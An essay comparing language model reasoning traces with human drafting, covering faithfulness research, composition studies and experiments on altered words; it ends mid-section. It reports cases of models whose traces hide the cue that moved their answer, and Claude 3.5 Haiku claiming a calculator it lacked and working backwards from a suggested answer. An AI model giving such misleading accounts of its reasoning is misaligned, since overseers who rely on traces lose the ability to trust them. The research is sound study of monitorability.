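# Whether language model reasoning traces transform conclusions the way drafting changes a writer's mind

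## Writing that reaches a conclusion and writing that reports one

A writer can reach a conclusion by writing or report one already held, and the resulting texts can look alike. This distinction comes from research on how people compose. It was later applied to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when they began to write out reasoning before answering. Readers learn something about where an answer came from if the written reasoning produced it, but if the model had the answer beforehand, the reasoning may have had no effect on it.

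The papers of Harry Blackmun, who sat on the US Supreme Court until 1994, contain a clear example of each kind of writing. In 1993, as The New York Times reported when the papers opened in 2004, Blackmun authorized his law clerks to draft a public statement against the death penalty. They spent several months looking for a suitable appeal to attach it to. Blackmun had therefore reached his conclusion before the statement was written, and before anyone had picked the case it was nominally about. Education Week's *Change of Heart* (2004) describes the other example, from a year earlier, when the Chief Justice assigned Anthony Kennedy to write for a 5-to-4 majority that upheld clergy-led prayers at public school graduations. After several months Kennedy told Blackmun that "my draft looked quite wrong". He wrote a new draft declaring the prayers unconstitutional. His change of sides created a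 new 5-to-4 majority, and the Court issued the opinion on June 24, 1992.

Composition research makes a related distinction between knowledge-telling, in which writers set down ideas as they come without changing them, and knowledge-transforming, in which working on the text also changes the ideas.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and produces new ones one at a time (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Each new token requires a forward pass, which is a single run of computation through the model's layers. The pass starts from all the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the next pass starts from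 the lengthened text.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text a model writes before its answer. Older models wrote one when a user asked them to think step by step. Reasoning models write one by default because their developers have trained them to reason at length before answering. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers, so training shapes the trace only through what the trace contributes to those answers (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

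When the model produces its answer, its input includes the trace as well as the question. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to working memory: the model writes down an intermediate result in one pass and uses it in later ones, which is the only way it can complete a long enough chain of steps. The trace can therefore always affect the answer, but on a given question the model may use it heavily or hardly at all.

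### The effect of a trace

The question can influence the trace, the trace can influence the answer, and the question can also influence the answer directly, because it is still in the input when the model answers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described these three causal links in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* They pointed out that a model can in principle use all three, since every token can depend on all the tokens before it, but may use only some of them on a particular task.

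They also measured how much the instructions affect the answer directly, rather than through the trace. They held the trace constant and added to the instructions a remark such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong number. GPT-3.5's accuracy at addition fell from 78.2% to 22.8%, while its accuracy on grade-school word problems barely changed (74.2% before, 74.6% after). GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the result shows that the direct effect can be large for one kind of problem and negligible for another, even in the same model.

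For the arrow from trace to answer, the quantity of interest is a difference between two probabilities:

P(answer | question, do(trace = t)) − P(answer | question, do(trace = t′))

Here P is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and t and t′ are two different traces for the same question. The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that an experimenter supplies the trace instead of letting the model produce it. This matters because traces and answers can vary together without either causing the other. Hard questions, for example, tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so someone who only compared long traces with short ones might blame the length for the errors. Swapping the trace while holding the question fixed rules out the question's difficulty as the cause of a change in the answer.

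An experimenter can easily swap one language model trace for another. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the preceding text, so a trace that the experimenter types in has the same effect as an identical one the model wrote. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses this in its experiments, which place a hint at the start of the trace and let the model continue as if it had written the hint itself. Nobody can run such an experiment on Kennedy. The record shows that he changed his mind during the drafting, but not that the drafting caused the change, which may have owed more to colleagues or the passing months. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the same point about models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*: a trace is not a cause of the answer just because it comes first.

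In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) put random content into GPT-4's written steps. Accuracy dropped from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication and from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition. If "answer" in the formula stands for the correct answer, the average effect of the model's own trace over the corrupted one is 0.776 for multiplication and 0.004 for addition. GPT-4 wrote out its working for both tasks, but the working had a large effect on accuracy only in multiplication.

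The size of the effect depends on the choice of t′, which can be an empty trace, a trace that stops halfway, a reworded one or one with a mistake in it. It also depends on what happens after the edit. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies "do" to a single step, replacing it with a contradictory one, and then lets the model rewrite all the later steps. A small effect there can mean either that the original step had no influence or that the model made up for its loss in the later steps.

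### Dependence and disclosure

An answer depends on a trace if changing the trace would have changed the answer. A trace discloses if it includes the considerations that actually influenced the answer. Dependence and disclosure often don't occur together.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied both questions together. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue in the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer. They then checked whether the trace credited the cue. They also had the model answer after each step of the trace and recorded its confidence in the final answer. The models included reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and distilled models, which learn by imitating the traces of a stronger reasoning model. Some traces credited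 the cue and others did not, and in both groups the model's confidence shifted during some traces and stayed flat during others.

| | The text discloses what moved the conclusion | The text leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **The conclusion depends on the text** | *Everyday:* A diner adds up the bill on a napkin and pays the total at the bottom. *Model:* A distilled model's trace credits the cue, and confidence in the cued answer climbs as the trace goes on. | *Everyday:* A manager who knows the director's favourite candidate draws up a slanted list of pros and cons, finds it convincing, and never mentions the director in it. *Model:* Confidence climbs in the same way, and the trace contains no mention of the cue. |
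| **The conclusion does not depend on the text** | *Everyday:* A tenant signs a lease to be near family, then writes to a friend and gives that reason. *Model:* QwQ-32B's trace credits the cue, but confidence is high before the first step and barely moves. | *Everyday:* An official hires a friend, then writes a memo about the friend's qualifications. *Model:* A reasoning model's confidence in the cued answer is high from the start, and the trace omits the cue. |

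The model examples in the bottom row are somewhat less secure than those in the top row. Steady confidence shows that cutting the trace short would have made little difference, but a serious error in the trace might still have changed the answer.

Researchers call both properties "faithfulness". Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe one line of work in which a trace is faithful if changing it changes the answer, and another in which it is unfaithful if it omits a cue that changed the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) sorts earlier studies in much the same way. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require both properties and more. They define a faithful trace as one with steps that matter to the conclusion, a conclusion that depends on the steps, a complete account of the critical causes, and sound reasoning, though they relax the last requirement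 because a model can itself reason badly. In their example, a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm, but the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the 32 into its last step and answer 32 without citing that line.

Some of the dispute over whether traces are trustworthy arises because studies measure different properties. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that much of the distrust rests on tests that plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it, and that such tests overstate the problem. Someone could accept that and still doubt, on other evidence, that a given trace influenced its answer. The word "unfaithful" covers two different faults, since a trace may have had no effect on the answer or may only be incomplete.

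### One multiplication with three possible histories

Suppose a model has to multiply 3,417 by 2,068 and writes this trace:

3,417 × 2,000 = 6,834,000
3,417 × 60 = 205,020
3,417 × 8 = 27,336
Total: 7,066,356

The model may have needed these lines to get the product right. They may only have improved its chances, if it would often have got the product right without them. Or the trace may be post-hoc, meaning that the model had already arrived at 7,066,356 internally and then filled in working to match. The lines are the same, and correct, in all three cases.

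Whether a trace could be reporting an answer the model had already reached depends on the model and the task. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had models multiply pairs of four-digit numbers with no written reasoning. GPT-5.2 got 33% right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 72% and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%. So GPT-5.2 would usually have needed the trace above, while GPT-5.5 could almost always have done without it. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to maximal helped more with multiplication, where its score rose from 14.2% to 97.8%, than with addition, where it rose from 76.6% to 98.4%.

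These figures show what a model can do without a trace, but not what it does with one. GPT-5.5 might still take its total from the written lines when they are there, much as a person who knows a phone number by heart may still read it off a card. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes whether a model needs its trace from whether a wrong trace constrains what comes next. One could test the second by changing 27,336 to 27,936 in the third line and seeing whether the total becomes 7,066,956.

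Reading a trace more carefully is no substitute for such an experiment. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write that the causal role of a trace "cannot be read off transcripts alone". Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote out arithmetic. The model computed the square root of 0.64, but it could not work out the cosine of 23,423 directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and apparently guessed. When the prompt also suggested a final answer of 4, the model worked backwards from that answer. The next step was to multiply by 5, so it wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which looks like any other intermediate result in the trace.

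### Four tests from the comparison with drafting

The two justices suggest four questions to put to a trace.

1. **Is the conclusion open when the writing starts?** Blackmun's was not. For models, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report that those trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before the trace begins. An early answer need not be a final one, however. Kennedy had already voted when the drafting began, and anyone who predicted the ruling from that vote would have been wrong.

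2. **Does changing the text change the conclusion?** The formula above measures this, provided that the edit ought to matter. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a pair of edits to arithmetic tasks. One alters an intermediate value, and a separate program works out what the new answer should be. The other changes the wording and keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay put. A model whose answer moves under both edits is sensitive to the text, but not in the way that a reasoner should be.

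3. **Do revisions alter the conclusion or only the wording?** In the second test an experimenter makes the change. Here the writer does. Kennedy's new draft reversed the ruling, whereas a writer can also rework every sentence of an opinion and leave the result alone. Traces often contain passages that begin with "wait" and go back over an earlier step, and such a passage may end in a new answer or in the old one again.

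4. **Can a reader find in the text what moved the conclusion?** This is the test of disclosure, and a text can pass the other three and fail it. Even a text that gives its reasons may conceal how its author came to them. The 1992 opinion argues that the prayers were unconstitutional. That its author had first set out to uphold them emerged, by the Times's account, from a letter in another justice's files.

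## How drafting changes what a writer understands

Writers often report that they find out what they think by writing it down. Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988), in *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, mention skilled writers whose own text surprised them. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could produce such surprises, but for a long time hardly anyone checked whether the writers' understanding had changed. When researchers checked, they found that most people's understanding stayed the same after a single piece of writing, though some ways of working made a change more likely.

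### Writing as problem-solving

In 1980 Linda Flower and John Hayes published a model of composing that later researchers have mostly built on or argued with. It divides writing into planning, translating and reviewing. In planning, the writer generates ideas, organises them and sets goals. In translating, the writer turns ideas into sentences, and in reviewing, the writer reads and edits the text so far. Writers can switch between these processes at any time, for example by stopping mid-sentence to plan or editing the first paragraph before starting the third. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, also stress that in this model the writer's goals direct the whole process, and that the three processes compete for limited mental capacity, so a writer struggling with wording has less attention left for the argument.

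Many of the goals concern the text's effect on its reader. Flower and Hayes thought that discovery came from pursuing these rhetorical goals. A writer who has to get a point across to a particular reader must look at the point again, and sometimes this leads to what they called a "Eureka, now I see it" moment. Experienced writers set more elaborate goals than beginners do, and they plan and revise more, which would explain why the writers who describe writing as discovery are usually experts.

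Hayes later rebuilt the model. In his 2012 version, the basic operations are proposing an idea, putting it into words, transcribing the words and evaluating the result. Planning uses all four, since a written plan is a small piece of writing. The writer's goals still control the process.

In *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987), Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia argued that beginners use a simpler process called knowledge-telling, not a weaker version of what experts do. The writer takes a cue from the assignment or the sentence just written, uses it to recall something, checks that it suits the topic and the genre, and writes it down. The result can be coherent because the writer's memory is already organised and the genre provides a pattern to follow.

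McCutchen (2011), in *From novice to expert*, gives the example of a seven-year-old who wrote about swimming while thinking aloud. What she said and what she wrote were almost the same. When she noticed that all her sentences started with "my", she wrote "My" on three consecutive lines and went on from there. McCutchen contrasts her with a newspaper's wine columnist, who thought about why the cabernet sauvignon grape makes wines last and worried about getting too technical before writing that the grape "provides backbone". The columnist did far more thinking per written word, but already knew why the wines last and used the extra thinking to decide how to tell readers, so effort alone does not show that a writer has learned anything.

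In knowledge-transforming, the writer works on two kinds of problem. Content problems are about what is true and whether the writer's beliefs are consistent. Rhetorical problems are about how to achieve the aims of the text. Working on one kind can create a problem of the other, and this exchange is supposed to change the writer's ideas.

Suppose a shopkeeper drafts a letter to the council opposing a new bus lane. To make it more convincing, she looks for a street that lost trade after getting a bus lane, but the only street with one that she can think of did better afterwards. She realises that her real objection is to the ban on loading, so she now has to argue for delivery hours instead. Her rhetorical problem (how to convince the council) became a content problem (whether bus lanes hurt shops), and the answer changed both her view and the purpose of the letter.

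Bereiter and colleagues looked for the two ways of working in 36 schoolchildren and six adults, who thought aloud while planning an essay on whether children should choose their school subjects. Raters graded each planner's main point. A plain yes or no got the lowest grade, and a distinct idea such as "The degree of choice should increase with age" got the highest. Planners with a lowest-grade point typically arrived at it in about 15 seconds, and the others took about six minutes. The raters also looked for six kinds of planning move, such as searching for a main point or checking whether all the ideas fit together. Planners with the simplest points used an average of 0.17 kinds, while the four with the most developed points, all adults, averaged 4.75.

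In a second experiment, students ranked three statements of the main point of an essay they had written earlier. One statement presented a side issue as the main point. Eleventh-graders tended to rank the statements correctly, while fifth-graders' rankings had no relation to the right order. The comparison had only eight students per grade, but it fits the idea that a knowledge-teller's text can have a main point that its author never set out to make.

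These experiments are good evidence that people compose in two different ways, but weaker evidence that one of those ways changes minds, because nobody recorded what the planners thought before they began. Someone who took six minutes may have formed a new view, or may have needed the time to put into words a complicated view they already held.

### Ideas that form in the sentence

David Galbraith objected that these models treat ideas as stored items that the writer fetches and then rearranges. He based his alternative on neural-network models of memory, and Galbraith and Baaijen explain it by comparing two ways of storing the fact that canaries can fly. In a model from 1969, "canary" is a point in a diagram with a link to "bird", which has a link to "can fly", and remembering means following the links. In a model from 2003, researchers instead train a network until the inputs "canary" and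 "can" produce the outputs "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The network uses one set of connection strengths for every fact it has learned, with no separate record of any of them, and assembles each answer afresh.

If human knowledge works in the second way, a writer has to put an idea together before expressing it. Galbraith's term for this is knowledge-constituting, and it runs in a cycle:

1. The topic activates the writer's network of knowledge, which settles into the pattern that best fits its connections. Galbraith calls these connections the writer's disposition towards the topic.
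2. The writer expresses as much of the pattern as will go into a burst of words. This is only an approximation, because one sentence cannot hold everything that the topic has activated.
3. The sentence feeds back into the network and damps down the part of the pattern that it has just expressed. The same topic now produces a different pattern, and the next burst expresses something that the last one left out.

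The writer discovers something when a burst of writing contains an idea that differs from the ones already in explicit memory. The idea can surprise the writer even though it comes entirely from what they implicitly knew.

Galbraith kept deliberate planning as a second process, in which writers evaluate and reorganise ideas they have already stored in memory or written down. This makes their understanding more coherent, but in his view it does not create new content. In this dual-process account, Galbraith expects understanding to grow most when a writer does both, though each process tends to interfere with the other. An outline makes ideas easier to organise, but it also reduces drafting to wording points the writer has already chosen. A writer who follows a train of thought from sentence to sentence may learn more, but can easily lose the reader.

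An experiment that Galbraith ran in 1992, described in *The development of understanding through writing* (Baaijen, 2012), gave the idea some early support. It used a questionnaire to measure self-monitoring, the extent to which people adapt their behaviour to their audience. If adapting ideas to readers produces discovery, high self-monitors should have the most new ideas. They did when they wrote notes, but those ideas were not associated with an increase in how well they felt they understood the topic. When people wrote full prose, low self-monitors had more new ideas, and these were associated with an increase in felt understanding.

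### Four ways that writing could produce learning

Flower and Hayes's mechanism and Galbraith's do not exhaust the possibilities. Klein (1999), in *Reopening inquiry into cognitive processes in writing-to-learn*, reviewed four hypotheses:

- Writers generate knowledge spontaneously while putting words down, "at the point of utterance".
- Writers get their ideas onto the page, reread them and draw new inferences.
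- Writers follow the structure of a genre, such as an argument, and this makes them work out how their ideas are related.
- Writers set rhetorical goals and then have to solve content problems to reach them.

The four hypotheses concern different parts of the process, so all of them could be true. Klein judged that research had supported the genre hypothesis, but that support for the other three was tentative or indirect.

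*Learning Science Through Writing* (Klein, 1999) compared 85 trainee teachers' explanations of a science demonstration before and after they wrote about it. One group watched objects float or sink in a tank. The other looked at three books, one resting on a spring, one on a thin board that bent and one on a table. Everyone wrote down an explanation, spent about 15 minutes writing an informal note about the demonstration, and then explained it again. Klein graded the explanations on a scale from earlier research on how people come to understand these topics.

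At the start, 21 trainees gave a top-grade explanation and so had no room to improve. Of the other 64 trainees, 24 (38%) improved their explanations. One trainee's explanation got worse. The improvement rate was 49% for floating and sinking but only 22% for the books, where trainees had to realise that a table pushes up on a book just as a spring does.

The notes show how some of the improvements came about. Many trainees applied their first explanation to each object in the order they had seen them, until they reached an object it did not fit. Two of the objects were wooden blocks labelled with the same weight, but only the larger one floated. One trainee, who had first attributed floating to "weight, consistency, shape", compared these blocks in the note and finally explained that things sink if they are heavy for their size. Another set out to defend the theory that weight determines whether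 an object floats, but had to admit that "there were a few objects that did not fit my theory".

The same technique often failed with the books. One trainee compared the three and concluded that the spring was a special case, because only the spring would bounce back. The trainee's first explanation was gravity alone, and the final one was gravity again, with "no change from before". Among trainees who had room to improve and explained the trials one by one, 11 of 17 improved on floating but only 4 of 19 improved on the books. Writing about the evidence helped when the evidence visibly contradicted the writer's theory, but most writers missed the contradiction when seeing it required a further insight.

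Klein's measure is better than a writer's own impression because he could compare the explanations with the physics. But all 85 trainees wrote, so he had no comparison group that only thought about the demonstration for 15 minutes. He had also asked everyone to try to build a better explanation. Some of the improvements that happened during writing may therefore have happened without it.

### An experiment on outlines and understanding

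In *Discovery Through Writing*, Baaijen and Galbraith (2018) tested the problem-solving account directly against Galbraith's. They recruited 84 students at the University of Groningen, half of them high self-monitors and half low. They analysed 78 and excluded the other six because of incomplete or incorrect tasks, a technical failure and, in one case, too little knowledge of the topic.

Each student spent ten minutes listing ideas about whether our growing dependence on computers and the internet is a good development. The experimenters then took the lists away. For the next five minutes, one randomly chosen group of students made an outline, while the other group wrote a single sentence summing up their opinion. Then everyone had 30 minutes to write an article for the university newspaper, with their outline or sentence in front of them. Immediately before and after writing the article,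 they rated how much they felt they knew about the topic, from 1 (very little) to 7 (a great deal).

Software recorded every keystroke, and the researchers used the records to place each writer on two scales. The first, global linearity, is high for someone who writes the article straight through and low for someone who keeps going back to insert text and writes sentences out of order. The second describes how people produce sentences. A controlled writer pauses longer before a sentence and then types long stretches cleanly, while a spontaneous writer pauses briefly, types a short burst and often changes it straight away. Two experienced writing tutors, one of them the principal investigator, graded the articles for quality.

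Both accounts imply that writers who restructure their text should gain more understanding, but they disagree about which kind of sentence writing helps. If discovery comes from fitting ideas to rhetorical goals, writers who control their sentences should gain more understanding and also produce better articles, because the same work leads to both. If Galbraith is right, writers who produce sentences spontaneously should gain more, as long as they aren't following an outline, and these gains should have no direct connection with the quality of the article.

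Writers who restructured more gained more understanding. Linearity correlated with change in understanding at −.24, accounting for about 6% of the variation in gains. Spontaneous sentences were associated with gains among students who had planned with one sentence (p = .007) and with losses among those who had made an outline (p = .03). Baaijen and Galbraith's explanation is that students with an outline were wording points they had already settled, so writing quickly was just a faster form of knowledge-telling.

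Overall, the correlation between article quality and gains in understanding was slightly negative and not statistically significant. In the one-sentence group, the best articles came from students who restructured the text and controlled their sentences, whereas students who wrote more spontaneous sentences tended to gain more understanding. Among students who restructured a lot, better articles were associated with larger gains for those without an outline, but with smaller gains for those with one. Baaijen and Galbraith suggest that the students with an outline had found it unworkable, and that they learned something but did not produce a coherent article. Better articles were also associated with larger gains among students who had rated their understanding highly at the start.

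Baaijen's thesis, which covers the same experiment, has the ratings of 80 writers:

| | Outline | One-sentence plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rating fell | 4 | 2 |
| Rating stayed the same | 27 | 24 |
| Rating rose | 9 | 14 |
| Average before writing | 4.55 | 4.66 |
| Average after writing | 4.62 | 5.00 |

The students' average rating rose by a third of a point with a one-sentence plan and hardly changed with an outline. Most students with a one-sentence plan still gave the same rating before and after.

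### Weaknesses in the evidence

The comparison between the two kinds of plan is the most secure part of the experiment because students were randomly assigned to one or the other. The difference in ratings after writing was statistically significant (p = .03), though the kind of plan explained only about 3% of the variation. Students were not assigned to restructure their articles or to write spontaneously, so those who did may have differed in other ways. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since someone who suddenly sees the topic differently will probably go back and rearrange the text. In addition, the linearity scale measures where writers made changes, but not whether those changes affected the meaning.

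Baaijen and Galbraith excluded one student from the analysis of understanding, a high self-monitor with a one-sentence plan who had restructured a great deal and whose rating had gone down. A three-way interaction was significant with this student included (p = .02) but not without them (p = .54). They report that the models were otherwise equivalent, so the main results do not depend on the exclusion. But the finer interactions in a sample of this size deserve little confidence if one student can determine whether an effect appears.

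In the thesis, Baaijen used somewhat different keystroke scales, left out the few students whose ratings fell, and added a measure of how far students seemed to have memorised their first ideas. Spontaneous sentences were again associated with gains in understanding, but this time the link held for high self-monitors, and for students who had memorised less and restructured more. The final model did not include the type of plan. The general link between spontaneous writing and gains therefore seems better supported than the claim that it depends on having no outline.

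The ratings are hard to interpret. Galbraith (2015), in *Conditions for Writing to Learn*, points out that feeling you understand something is different from learning, and that a writer who feels better informed may only have become more attached to a misconception. A writer's rating on a seven-point scale can also fall because they have learned something useful. Frank Keil and his colleagues found that people who write out how something works often rate their understanding lower afterwards, because the attempt reveals how little they knew.

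In Galbraith's earlier studies, increases in these ratings correlated strongly with the number of new ideas that people listed after writing, at about .70 under some conditions. The Groningen students also listed their ideas again at the end, but those whose ratings rose had not listed more new ideas that they considered important, and they had listed fewer minor ones. This fits poorly with the idea that understanding grows because writing sentences produces new content. Baaijen suggests that minor ideas may have become major ones during writing, which is possible, but her data do not show it.

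It was also not measured whether the students changed their opinion. Those who wrote a one-sentence plan gained the most, and they had written down their overall view before starting the article. They may have come to understand the same view better. That would be an effect of drafting, but a smaller one than Kennedy's reversal. Experiments that assign or alter people's statements come closer to testing whether people change their position.

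Galbraith and Al-Saadi report in *A dual-process model of L1 writing processes* that more recent studies of first-language writing support the account's main claims. They also suggest that writing a rough draft first may ease the conflict between learning and writing well. Much of this evidence comes from Galbraith and his collaborators, so tests by independent researchers would be valuable.

### Writing assignments in schools

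There is far more evidence on whether writing helps pupils learn a subject. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments with 6,235 pupils in grades 1 to 12. Most compared classes that had writing activities with classes that did not, and the rest compared more writing with less. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.41), where the standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a summary for teachers, explains this as a little over 61% of the pupils who wrote doing better than the average pupil in the comparison group.

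Effects were almost identical in science, social studies and mathematics. They varied more with other features of the studies:

| Type of study or activity | Average effect | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.21 | 31 |
| No random assignment | 0.42 | 25 |
| Prompts to reflect on one's own learning | 0.40 | 30 |
| No such prompts | 0.15 | 25 |
| Test of applying knowledge | 0.45 | 17 |
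| Multiple-choice test | 0.10 | 15 |

These figures come from Clearing House Unterricht. None of the contrasts was statistically reliable, so they are only weak evidence about where writing helps most. The safer estimate of writing's causal effect on learning is 0.21, because random assignment rules out the possibility that the classes that did writing activities were better to begin with.

The Hechinger Report's *Evidence increases for writing during math class* notes that in 18% of the studies behind the average, pupils who wrote learned less than those who did not. Graham and colleagues looked for a kind of assignment that reduced learning but could not find one.

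These experiments show that writing about a subject usually improves test scores a little, but not that it does so by changing the writer's ideas. A pupil who summarises a lesson on photosynthesis has to recall it and put it in order, which may be enough to help the pupil remember it, even if the writing is only knowledge-telling. The tests also covered material with known right answers, which pupils had usually studied in class as well, and test scores don't show what happened while a pupil was writing.

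In a 2004 study from the collection, Hand, Hohenshell and Prain had 73 tenth-graders write a textbook-style explanation of a biotechnology topic for younger students. Half of them then wrote a newspaper article expanding on their ideas, while the others copied from the board or did worksheets. The students who wrote the article scored 0.70 standard deviations higher on the next test and 1.09 higher eight weeks later. This large benefit could have come from rethinking the topic, explaining it a second time, or spending the time on something more demanding than a worksheet.

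Klein (2019) reports in *Integrating Social and Psychological Perspectives on Writing as a Learning Activity* that learning journals, in which students write about what they have just studied, had small and inconsistent effects without systematic prompts. When researchers added questions such as "What main points haven't I understood yet?", the effects became moderately strong and reliable. Fifth-graders needed training and a worked example before they could use the questions. University students eventually learned more without the questions, presumably because they had begun to ask them on their own.

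### Conditions that favour a change

Drafting often does not change what the writer understands. In Groningen, 57 of 80 students reported no gain in understanding, and in Klein's experiment 40 of the 64 trainees with room to improve did not improve. The tasks lasted only 30 and 15 minutes respectively, and the understanding of people who redraft something for months may change more often. No experiment has followed writers for that long with a comparable measure.

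A change is more likely under these conditions, though the evidence for some is much better than for others:

- The writer has a general aim but has not fixed the sequence of points in advance. This is the only condition here that researchers tested by random assignment with a measure of understanding before and after, and the measure was a self-rating.
- The writer reorganises the text as a whole while drafting. The association is weak, and a change of mind could be the cause of the reorganising.
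- The writer composes sentences quickly and revises them on the spot. This too is only an association, and it may hold only without an outline.
- The writing brings the writer up against a fact that does not fit. Klein's trainees improved most often when they compared cases that their first explanation could not handle, provided that they could see the mismatch.
- The writer has a reason to ask what is still unclear. Prompted journals do better than unprompted ones, although the outcome in those studies is what students learned, which need not involve giving up an earlier view.

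## Experiments that assign or alter people's own words

The students in Groningen wrote what they liked, but other psychologists have told people which side to argue, and have secretly altered people's answers before handing them back. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to swapping a model's trace. They also provide the baseline needed to judge whether a model responds to an altered trace differently from how people respond to altered words of their own.

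These experiments involved little drafting in the full sense. The longest writing task took five minutes, and in some experiments people only picked a face or marked a point on a scale.

### Arguing for a position one rejects

Since the 1950s, social psychologists have asked people to argue for positions they reject and then measured their attitudes. The usual explanation for any change in attitude is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs and adjust one to fit the other. Many versions of the theory predict that attitudes will change mainly when people felt free to refuse, because those who felt they had no choice can attribute what they wrote to the instructions.

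The evidence for this came from small experiments. Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment had ten students in each group and found a very large effect, 2.40 standard deviations. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 of them in the main analysis.

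At most of the universities, students learned that a committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. Some then had to write arguments in favour of the rise. Others got the same task, but the experimenter first reminded them that they could refuse. A control group, also free to refuse, wrote about other topics that future committees should look into. Everyone had three to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, then rated their agreement with the rise from 1 to 9. Most had also rated their agreement in a survey at least a week earlier.

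| What the students wrote | Average rating afterwards | Average change since the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for the policy, simply instructed | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions on other topics | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Reminding students that they were free to refuse made them feel freer but made no difference to their views on the policy. Their views did depend on what they wrote, and those who were free to refuse and argued for the policy ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than the control group, though still strongly opposed.

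The control group, shown in the right-hand column, became almost half a point more favourable without writing anything in support of the policy. Only about half of the one-point change in the other groups can therefore be due to the arguments. Comparing attitudes before and after without a control group would have roughly doubled the estimated effect.

The cause of the remaining half-point is less clear. Students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the control group, as dissonance theory predicts. But within the group that was free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the policy, which doesn't fit the idea that they changed their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues also consider self-persuasion, in which people find reasons for a position and are swayed by them, which would be closer to what happens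 in drafting. Even so, the control group differed in what it thought about as well as what it wrote, so silently listing the benefits of higher fees for five minutes might have had the same effect.

Critics of the replication have focused on the result about choice. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that students who were simply told what to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings in the equivalent group and still reported support for the theory. They also reviewed about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind, which averaged 17 people per group and none of which was preregistered. The critics may be right about choice, but their objection does not affect the difference between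 students who argued for the policy and those who wrote about something else.

### Reading one's own argument as a stranger's

People often judge their own arguments leniently. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, measured this by having people evaluate their own arguments without knowing who had written them.

The researchers gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems online. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and explained their choice in writing. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their answer. For one problem, the researchers presented the person's own answer and explanation as the other participant's, and told the person that they had originally given a different answer.

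When the researchers described the trick at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected more of their arguments for wrong answers (66%) than for right answers (41%).

A second experiment, with 174 people, added a first step in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they wrote. On the problem that the researchers later tampered with, 141 people kept their first answer and 23 changed it. Participants gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones (13% and 17%). Most of these arguments were therefore post-hoc, as some traces are.

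The best comparison is within the 86 people who missed the trick. Nineteen changed their answer while writing their arguments, but 50 rejected those same arguments when they were presented as a stranger's. This suggests a limit to how much writers learn by rereading, since flaws may be easier to see in an argument that seems to be someone else's.

However, besides changing the author's name, the trick gave people a new answer to defend, so some may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to an answer they believed was theirs. People who had been wrong also saw the right answer attributed to them, so they may have recognised it as right without spotting the flaw in their old argument. The 86 were not typical either, because people who had answered correctly noticed the trick twice as often as people who had not (61% against 30%). The comparison therefore leaves out many of the better reasoners.

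### Witnesses who review an altered report

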